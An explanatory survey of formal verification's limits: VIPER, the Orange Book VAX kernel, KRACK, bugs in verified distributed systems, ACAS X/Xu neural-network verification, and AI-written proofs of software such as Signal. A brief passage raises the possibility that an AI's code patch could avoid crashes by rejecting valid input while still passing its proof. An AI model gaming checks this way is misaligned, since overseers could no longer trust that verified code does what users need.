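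Charter Technologies sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 for misrepresenting what had been proved about VIPER. Charter's own brochure for VIPER development tools was one of the places where Cohn found the claim of a proof. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

Neither review reports a design error in the finished chips, and no valid theorem about VIPER turned out to be false. The reasoning did not go far enough to support the sellers' claim. People have made similar claims about later systems. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the seL4 project explains in its FAQ that its proofs do not mean this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main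 theorem well enough to teach it.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

VIPER had no agreed standard for what its proof should cover, but the US Department of Defense wrote one for secure operating systems. Time-sharing computers, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one machine at once, and the armed forces wanted to keep secret and top-secret files on the same machine. Such a system must prevent users with only a secret clearance from reading top-secret files. It must also prevent programs from writing information where people with lower clearances could read it, because a program run by a user with a top-secret clearance may contain hidden code that copies what it reads into a less classified file.

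The Department's criteria, known as the Orange Book, ranked systems from D (minimal protection) to A1. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) explain in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that A1 required a proof that a formal specification of the system's design obeys the security rules, but not that the program implements the design. One earlier project suggested that trained specialists could verify two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, verifying the nearly 50,000 statements of Digital's kernel would have taken roughly 40 to 115 person-years, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

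Computer scientists disagreed about whether proving the design alone was worthwhile. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, called the official standard "nonsense" because a verified design gives no reason to trust a program until somebody shows that the program implements it. They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and another wrote the specification. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that a proof about code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, so people should look for flaws in the design first. He also thought it unrealistic to prove a whole commercial system, since the vendor would have released several new versions before anyone finished.

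Digital sought an A1 rating for a virtual machine monitor, a program that divides one computer into several simulated ones and controls what passes between them. It conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989. The tests went very well, and the developers were confident the kernel could earn the rating. The formal specification of its design, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, was still incomplete when Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

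### Too late for its market

By the time of the field tests, the VAX computers that Digital had written the kernel for were slower and more expensive than newer models. To save development time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in a building, and potential customers complained. Export controls would have hampered sales even to NATO allies. Above all, Digital was about to offer a time-sharing system "in a world that had largely moved to work stations", in the words of Steven Lipner, the manager responsible. The company had plans to deal with these problems but didn't expect sales to repay the cost.

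Lipner decided to cancel the project, though some colleagues believed there were enough buyers. But other high-security products sold badly too. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to receive an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with the next rating down, so the company gave up further formal work.

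MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. A demonstrably secure system took so long to develop and evaluate that it was expensive and outdated when it reached the market. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, spent five years in evaluation before receiving an A1 rating in 1991. Government buyers asked for high security, then often waived the requirement and bought something cheaper and newer. With fewer buyers to share the cost, each secure system became even more expensive.

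The figures in Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, show how few products reached the top ratings.

| Rating | Completed evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|
| A1 (verified design) | 4 |
| B3 | 5 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B1 | 28 |
| C2 | 32 |
| C1 | 1 |

Some products appear more than once because their makers had several versions evaluated, so the number of different A1 systems may be even smaller. The government eventually shifted its effort to the modest C2 rating under the slogan "C2 by '92".

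The security rules may also have been a poor match for what people needed. Lipner reports that a Navy experiment found a message system built on them almost unusable. Designers had to exempt certain trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened what a proof about the rules could guarantee. The Orange Book was written in the expectation that commercial customers would want such controls, but they did not use them.

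The machine, the network and the customers changed faster than the VAX kernel team could finish its work. No attack or counterexample defeated the kernel's security argument. seL4 later succeeded with a similar aim and far less code, and Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012), in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, still drew lessons from the VAX project about layering and keeping a kernel small.

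### WPA2 and the proof of its handshake

WPA2, unlike the VAX kernel, reached nearly everyone. It has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s by encrypting the traffic between a device and the access point. Both sides already share a secret, which on a home network comes from the password. They use it to agree on a fresh session key in a four-message handshake:

1. The access point sends a random number.
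2. The device picks its own random number, computes the session key from both numbers and the shared secret, and sends its number back.
3. The access point computes the same key and sends a message that proves it knows the key.
4. The device acknowledges this message and installs the key, i.e. begins to encrypt with it.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved two main properties of this handshake: an outsider cannot learn the session key, and each side can be sure of the other's identity.

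The encryption itself relies on a counter. For each packet, the device combines the session key K with the current counter value n to produce a string of bits, S(K, n). If P is the packet's content and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, the device sends

C = P ⊕ S(K, n)

and raises the counter. Cryptographers had proved this kind of encryption secure as well, on the assumption that no counter value ever occurs twice with the same key.

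If a value does repeat, the string S(K, n) cancels out. Two packets P₁ and P₂ encrypted with the same string give

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An eavesdropper who knows or guesses P₁ can then compute P₂ without the key. Suppose the string is 0011 and the packets are 0101 and 1100. The device sends 0110 and 1111. The eavesdropper combines these to get 1001, then combines that with the known packet, 0101, to get the other packet, 1100.

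### How KRACK repeats the counter

Messages get lost on a radio link, so the access point repeats message 3 if no acknowledgement arrives. Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how to exploit this repetition in an attack they named KRACK. The attacker relays messages between the two sides but holds back message 4, so the access point sends message 3 again. By then the device has installed the key and may have sent encrypted packets. When the repeated message arrives, the device reinstalls the same key, which resets the counter to its starting value. Its next packets reuse counter values it has already used with that key.

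The attack was worse on Linux and Android devices that used certain versions of a common Wi-Fi program. The program erased the key from memory after first installing it. When message 3 arrived again, the program installed a key of all zeros, so an attacker could easily read the traffic. Windows and iOS largely escaped this form of the attack because they ignored repeated copies of message 3, which violated the Wi-Fi standard.

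KRACK did not contradict either property of the handshake. The attacker never learns the session key the two sides agreed on, even if a faulty device then uses an all-zero key instead, and cannot impersonate either side in a handshake. Vanhoef and Piessens point out that the model behind the proof did not specify when a device should install the key. The encryption proof also remained valid, since it assumed that counter values don't repeat. Each proof covered one part of WPA2, but neither showed that the handshake would keep counter values from repeating, and KRACK exploited that gap.

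Murray and van Oorschot argue that one can judge whether a model matches reality only for a particular property. The handshake model was good enough to show that the key stays secret. But users wanted their traffic to stay secret, and to show that, the model also had to include key installation, repeated messages and the counter. The flaw was in the standard itself, and the attack was published 12 years after the proof.

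A small patch stops a device from resetting its counter when it receives message 3 again. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built a much more detailed model in Tamarin, a prover for security protocols. It includes the counters, the installation of keys and the handshake's interactions with other parts of WPA2. The model reproduces the KRACK attacks on the unpatched protocol, and the team proved that the patched protocol prevents them. Formal methods could therefore deal with the attack once the model included the relevant behaviour.

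### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The handshake proof covered the design of a protocol. Some later projects proved properties of running programs, including distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even when machines crash and messages get lost. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three of these systems: IronFleet from Microsoft Research, Verdi from the University of Washington and Chapar from MIT. Their developers had proved, for example, that a group of servers gives its clients the same answers as a single reliable server would.

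The researchers reviewed the code and tested the systems, focusing on the proofs' assumptions. They found 16 bugs. Some of these crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and others undermined the verification itself.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | The network delivered a message twice, which the proof had assumed could not happen |
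| Specification | 3 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 2 | The tools could accept an incorrect program |

Most of the bugs were in the shim layer, a small piece of unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system. It sends and receives messages, saves data to disk and translates between data formats. A proof has to make assumptions about each of these operations, for example that saved data survives a crash. In one case, a server could lose its data if it crashed while replacing its saved state. In the claim E, M ⊨ P, the program model M was right but the environment assumption E was wrong.

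The specification bug in the table concerned IronFleet. Suppose a client asks a server to add $100 to an account, and the server does so, but its reply gets lost. The client sends the request again. The server should recognise the repeat and not add another $100. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification didn't require it. When the researchers removed the protection from the program, it still passed verification, so a later programmer could have removed it by accident without verification catching the mistake. Specifications that an AI writes can omit intended requirements in the same way.

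The verification tools had few bugs, but these were potentially more damaging, because a tool that accepts incorrect programs can make any proof worthless. Large verification projects depend on scripts that run the prover on many files and collect the results, and these scripts are rarely checked as carefully as the prover.

Defenders of verification can point out that none of the 16 bugs was in the protocols for getting servers to agree despite crashes and lost messages, which is the hardest part of such a system. The researchers did find protocol errors in bug reports for comparable unverified systems. Similarly, Csmith's earlier tests of CompCert found bugs mostly in the unverified parts of the compiler.

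The comparison is limited because the three systems were research prototypes with few users. They had not had the years of use that expose rare errors, and the unverified systems had much larger user communities to report bugs. But the trusted parts were small enough to be practical to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit, PK, that focuses on these parts, for instance by introducing network and disk faults, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

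## Aircraft collision avoidance with tables and neural networks

Most of the programs described so far consist of code that people or AI agents wrote line by line. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems both with lookup tables and with neural networks, and researchers have tried to verify both kinds, so these systems show how this difference affects a proof.

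### What ACAS X advises

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA began developing ACAS X to replace it. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It advises pilots only on vertical movement, with advisories such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It can also report "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need not do anything.

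ACAS X takes its advice from a table that a program computed in advance. The designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and penalized near collisions heavily and alerts lightly. The program then scored every advisory at about 648.6 billion points, each a combination of distances, speeds, an angle and the previous advisory. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest points and chooses the advisory with the best score. No human-written rule explains a particular entry in the table, a difficulty that also arises with neural networks.

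### Regions where the advice is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) considered the table too large to verify directly, so they used geometry to work out where each advisory is safe and then compared the table with the result.

The instruction "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" sets a minimum climb rate of 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more, about 8 feet per second squared. At that minimum acceleration, an aircraft in level flight reaches 25 feet per second in about 3.1 seconds and gains about 39 feet in that time. After t seconds, it is therefore at least 25t − 39 feet above its starting height.

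Suppose another aircraft, called the intruder, approaches head-on in level flight. It is 8,000 feet away and closing at 800 feet per second. It comes within 500 feet horizontally after 7,500 / 800 ≈ 9.4 seconds, when the climbing aircraft has gained at least 195 feet. The two need more than 100 feet of vertical separation, so the advisory is safe if the intruder flies less than 95 feet above the climbing aircraft's starting height. The advisory's safe region is the set of all situations that pass this kind of test.

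The team proved the regions correct in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in a compact form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

Here init contains simple starting conditions, and L means that the current advisory is safe in the current situation. The square brackets describe one cycle, in which ACAS X either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the old one, the pilot chooses an acceleration that complies, and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of cycles, and nocol means that no near collision occurs.

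*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to generate such regions automatically, reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work. But a new version of the table does not need a new proof, because the regions contain symbols instead of fixed distances and accelerations.

### Billions of counterexamples

Once the regions were known, checking a table entry took only simple arithmetic. Assuming that pilots respond after three seconds, the team found that at 97.7% of the points, either the table's advice was safe or no advisory was provably safe. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice fell outside its safe region although another advisory would have been safe.

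*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes an encounter in which two aircraft approach head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. The table's advice is "do not climb", and a pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining about 68 feet.

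| Height after 20 seconds, relative to the start | Aircraft with ACAS X | Intruder | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot keeps climbing | 660 ft | 100 ft | 560 ft |
| Pilot follows "do not climb" | 68 ft | 100 ft | 32 ft |

The advice creates a near collision that would not have happened without it. The ACAS X developers had found the same behaviour in simulations and were correcting it.

Many other counterexamples are harmless because ACAS X can change its advice a few seconds later. The team therefore defined larger regions, in which a later advisory can still prevent a near collision. The table violated this weaker condition at between 32 million and 899 million points, depending on how quickly and strongly pilots were assumed to react. Some of these points may still be safe, since the condition is stricter than necessary.

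Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because it covers only the listed points. Suppose advisories A, B and C score 10, 0 and 6 at one point, and 0, 10 and 6 at the next. A has the highest score at the first point and B at the second. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so C has the highest score, although checking the top advisory at each of the two points would have missed it. The intruder in the model is also assumed to fly straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the safe regions to intruders that act independently.

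### Forty-five networks instead of a table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turning left or right. Its table needed over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers, so developers trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

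Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It produces a score for each of five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. The network has 300 units in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each unit adds up weighted outputs from the layer before, plus a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the sum z. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

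An engineer can correct one entry in a table without changing the rest, but each of the network's roughly 13,000 weights can affect many encounters, so retraining it to correct one answer may change others. Aircraft certification also expects code to be traceable to requirements, and no one can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

### How Reluplex checks a network

If we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear formulas. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can then efficiently determine whether any input gives a forbidden output. But n units can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an SMT solver that splits the problem into cases only when necessary.

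A network with two units shows how. The first unit receives the input x, the second receives −x, and the output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

To check whether y can reach 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1, the solver starts with every value at 0 and temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent.

1. It sets y to 0.5, which requires an output of 0.5 from one of the units, say the first.
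2. The first unit's input is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
3. That input is x, so x is now 0.5. The second unit receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0.

Everything now fits, and x = 0.5 is a solution. The solver never had to consider the units' on and off cases separately.

Suppose the solver must check whether y can reach 1.1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit can output up to 1, so the ranges alone don't rule it out. Repairs like those above keep failing, so the solver splits on the first unit, treating on and off as separate cases. If that unit is on, x is at least 0. The second unit's input is then at most 0, so it is off, and y = x ≤ 1. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0, and y = −x ≤ 1. So y cannot reach 1.1, and the solver checked two cases instead of four.

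Reluplex splits on a unit only after five failed repairs. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. Reluplex solved eight simple queries about these networks in at most 93 seconds each, while the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 could not solve any of them within four hours per query.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties. One was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours. The table shows this property and five others.

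| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
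| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer in time | not reported |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 |

The last result exposed a real difference between the network and the original table, which the developers planned to remove by retraining. In the fourth row, the specification was wrong. The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. The solver is also part of the trusted base. It uses rounded numbers for speed, and although it limits the rounding errors, Katz and colleagues do not guarantee that its answers are always right.

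### Correct answers that end in a collision

Each of these properties concerns a single output. In flight, the aircraft turns in response to the network's advice, which changes the network's next inputs, so safety depends on a long sequence of outputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole feedback loop under generous assumptions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

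They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs. They then divided all near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each in one-second steps, running the networks to see which earlier situations could have led there. They usually needed no more than a minute to find a path that began with the aircraft out of range of each other and ended in a near collision. When they replayed it without the rounding, the near collision still happened. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it when the network's advice turned it back into that path.

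The property about an intruder directly ahead does not cover an intruder coming from behind. Even where it applies, it requires only some turn. A network could satisfy it by alternating each second between "strong left" and "strong right". Each turn would be 3 degrees, so the aircraft would return to its original heading every two seconds and keep flying towards the intruder. Something similar may have contributed to one of the near collisions Bak and Tran found. The advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the end, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder's actual direction had barely changed.

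Random simulation rarely finds near collisions. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 per 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches of 1.5 million contained none.

They did prove the rounded system safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. With rounded inputs, a network behaves like a large lookup table, so the method works for networks of any size, as long as they have few inputs. Five inputs with 100 possible values each already give 10¹⁰ combinations, and a camera image has millions of inputs.

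Katz and colleagues suggested another way to close the gap, by combining their solver with safe regions like those of Jeannin and colleagues. If a network's advice always stays inside a region proven safe, the theorem about that region covers the rest of the flight.

### How far the tools have come

Researchers have compared their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The tool α,β-CROWN won in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and again in 2026. It encloses each unit's output between straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. In the two-unit example, with x between −1 and 1, the upper lines are

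ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding them gives y ≤ 1 without splitting the problem into cases. In larger networks the bounds are usually too loose at first, so the tool also splits the problem and tightens the bounds in each case. It does much of this work on graphics processors.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. ACAS Xu remains one of the benchmarks, alongside image classifiers. Rounding remains a difficulty because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while the networks compute with rounded numbers. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network. A counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001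 still earns points, but it does not refute the other tool's proof.

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that the benchmark networks mostly have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. A model with 200 billion parameters has 40,000 times as many as a network with 5 million.

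### Properties nobody can write down

Better tools may narrow that gap, but they also need a property to prove. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so "directly ahead and approaching" translates into limits on a few numbers. A camera system's inputs are pixel brightness values, and nobody knows a formula over those values that picks out exactly the images showing a pedestrian. Developers instead train the system on labelled photographs, and the labels give the right answer only for those photographs.

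Researchers therefore often prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one input do not change the answer. For an input x and a limit δ, every input x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ must get the same answer. Katz and colleagues tested this for five inputs to an ACAS Xu network. For one of them, the advice stayed the same for all changes of up to 0.025 but not for all changes of up to 0.05.

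Robustness doesn't require the label to be right. If a network classifies a pedestrian as a lamp post, a solver may be able to prove that it will keep doing so for any pixel changes within the limit. Robustness also doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step to the left, because that changes many pixels by a large amount.

A specification for the whole car can avoid defining "pedestrian", for example by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object. But someone must then either assume or prove that the camera system detects those objects, and proving it brings back the original problem.

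"Harmful request" is harder still to specify. A nurse and a poisoner might ask about a lethal dose in exactly the same words. No formula over the text alone can separate the two requests, because they differ only in who is asking and why. A filter can provably block a fixed list of phrases, but people can reword their requests. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that properties of generative models are harder to identify and formalise than those of classifiers, and that researchers mostly test language models by running many queries. Systems such as AgentCore leave the model unverified and check its tool calls instead.

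## Proofs written by AI for existing software

Language models are too large for today's tools to verify, but they can write proofs about ordinary programs. Until recently, such proofs took too much labor for most software. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. In October and November 2026, two research teams reported that AI agents had proved properties of widely used software within weeks.

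### Why proofs suit language models

When a proof checker examines every step, it matters little that language models make mistakes or that nobody can read a proof of a million lines. Kleppmann argues that writing proofs is among the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof, and the agent has to try again.

Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*, measured how well AI agents can write proofs for existing software. They took 849 functions from verified systems written in Rust, including an operating system and a storage system, and deleted the proofs but kept the code and specifications. An agent had to supply each missing proof. It could run the verifier any number of times but could not change the code or the specification, and a separate program checked for cheating. The best agent completed over 80% of the tasks and spent an average of 7.2 minutes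 on each. GPT-4o, an older model, had completed 20% or less on three similar projects. The agents also finished 33 proofs that the operating system's developers had not yet completed.

Other projects report similar time savings. According to Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof language, Ilya Sergey used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to verify part of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. The developers of another blockchain write on category.xyz that a proof took them four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and that agents could probably do over 95% of it now. Both savings are estimates, because neither project did the same work with and without AI.

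### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem that produced AI-written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries already in use. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of partly random inputs. A fuzz test is a small program that passes whatever bytes it receives to part of a library. It has no correct answers to compare the results with, so it detects only signs of trouble, such as a crash.

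The team turned these tests into theorems by replacing "the inputs we tried" with "every input". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions. For every input b, the theorem states that

if size(b) < 64 MB, then the program exits normally when run on b

Claude proved properties of the form E, M ⊨ P for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test enters a library. M is the compiled program in RISC-V machine code. E is a model of the processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and a single thread. P is a normal exit, which excludes crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions the programmers expected always to hold). The prover Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

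The number of inputs under 64 MB has over 150 million digits, so testing can't cover them all. Suppose someone plants a bug that crashes a library only if two four-byte numbers in a file differ by exactly 7,919. A fuzzer that picks the numbers at random triggers the bug about once in 2³² attempts, which takes about 50 days on average at a thousand attempts per second. Favouring inputs that reach new parts of the code, as many fuzzers do, doesn't help here, because a difference of 7,918 runs the same code as any other harmless difference. A proof has to cover every difference, so nobody can complete it until the bug is gone.

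The libraries had bugs of this kind. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a region of memory.

### Why the proofs are so long

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, or about 750,000 per entry point. OpenNET describes a program with 18,000 machine instructions whose proof took about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. By comparison, seL4's proof took 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions.

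Machine code is harder to reason about than C because compilation removes most of the program's structure. A C program may declare a list of 100 entries and use i as a position in it. The compiled program only adds two numbers and reads whatever is stored at the resulting address. The proof must show that the first number is still the start of the list, that the second is within its length, and that no earlier instruction has overwritten either. It must do this for every instruction that touches memory, and every loop needs an invariant. The compiled program also contains the parts of the standard C library that it uses, including the startup code that runs first, so even a short program can need a very long proof.

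In return, the proof already covers any mistakes the compiler made, so the team didn't have to compare the C code with the machine code separately, as was done for seL4. The team also didn't have to rewrite the libraries in a language built for verification. The extra length takes computing time, but no human has to read it.

### Programs that exit normally and do the wrong thing

A library that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy all these theorems. Developers of a working library are unlikely to release such a version, but a milder form of the problem is plausible because Claude also patched the code. A patch can prevent a crash by rejecting files that the library should accept, and the no-crash proof would still succeed.

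*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested this risk by asking two language models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious security flaws. A patch passed only if it closed every known line of attack and didn't wrongly change the program's behaviour. Few patches passed. Some fixed only part of the vulnerable code, and others subtly changed what the program did. The study did not examine the patches from Anthropic's project, so its low success rate may not apply to them. Still, it shows that someone has to check a patched library for more than crashes.

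The property also misses most logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a library that accepts an expired security certificate still exits normally.

Claude proved stronger properties for a few programs. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, RFC 1950. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior. To check the description, the team ran 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one, CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

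### The computers people actually use

The environment model is also narrow. The proofs cover a single RISC-V file with everything built in. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, and they usually load the C library separately when the program starts.

The security company Zellic and a partner have begun to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for an x86 program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The function strcmp, which compares two pieces of text, illustrates the difficulty. In the small C library used in the RISC-V proofs, it has 14 instructions, four of them jumps. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor is optimised for speed and has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps. On x86, glibc also runs about ten times as many different instructions before the main program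 begins.

This proof still assumes a particular model of processor, an operating system that always provides the memory requested, and no interference from outside the program. The program may also crash during start-up without violating the theorem, as long as it has done nothing forbidden before then. These assumptions are reasonable for a first result, but anyone relying on the theorem has to check that their own computer meets them.

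### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind chose a more demanding property. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how AI agents called AlphaProof Code verified the core protections of Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The agents verified these protections down to the machine instructions. The proof of WPA2's handshake left out the step of installing a key, but a proof about the compiled program can't leave out such a step if it affects the stated property.

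Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at over three million lines of Lean, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The proof covers a small test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages, not all of libsignal, Signal's code library.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs, and Signal's staff commented on the method. People had to review only about 1% of the code, because Lean checks the proofs. DeepMind has published the files, so outsiders can inspect the theorems (Newzroom dot Africa, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security*, 2026).

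The trusted base still includes Lean's checker, the model of the processor and the statement of what "secure" means. A proof about the code must also assume that the mathematical problems Signal's encryption depends on are too hard for an attacker to solve.

DeepMind tested its specification by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. The test is useful because a specification that was too weak would have let the faulty code pass, as IronFleet's did. But two bugs are a small sample, and DeepMind already knew about both.

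### AI-written models of real systems

Both projects avoided one source of error by reasoning about the compiled program itself. Many other projects ask an AI to read the code and write a simplified model of it, then prove properties of the model. If the model doesn't match the code, those properties may not hold for the code.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on eleven real systems, from a simple lock in an operating system to programs that let several servers agree on shared data. The AI has to describe each system in TLA⁺, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. The benchmark checks whether the description is valid TLA⁺, runs, satisfies the system's invariants, and conforms to the real code.

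To measure conformance, the researchers add logging statements to the real system, run it, and test whether the model permits the recorded sequence of events. If the toy railway's log showed both signals turning red and the model had no such step, the two would disagree. The score is

conformance = n<sub>c</sub> / n<sub>t</sub>

where n<sub>t</sub> is the number of different actions that the researchers log, and n<sub>c</sub> is the number that occur in the logs and always match the model.

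*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that leading language models score near 100% on valid syntax but only around 46% on conformance to the code being modeled. When the SysMoBench team asked Claude to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm, Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper. That model passed the other checks but had little to do with Etcd's code.

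Another error concerned ZooKeeper, whose servers elect a leader by voting. The real code keeps only each server's latest vote, but the AI's model also kept the old ones. Suppose there are three servers, and a candidate needs two votes to win. Servers A and B each vote for themselves, and C votes for A and then switches to B. The real code would hold one vote for A and two for B, but the AI's model would hold two for each, enough for both to win.

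| Voter | Votes in the real code | Votes in the AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | B | B |
| C | B | A, B |
| Candidates with two votes | B | A and B |

The model allows two leaders at once, although the real code elects only B, so this mistake would cause a false alarm. A model that left out a possible failure would be worse, because the proof would succeed even though the code could still fail.

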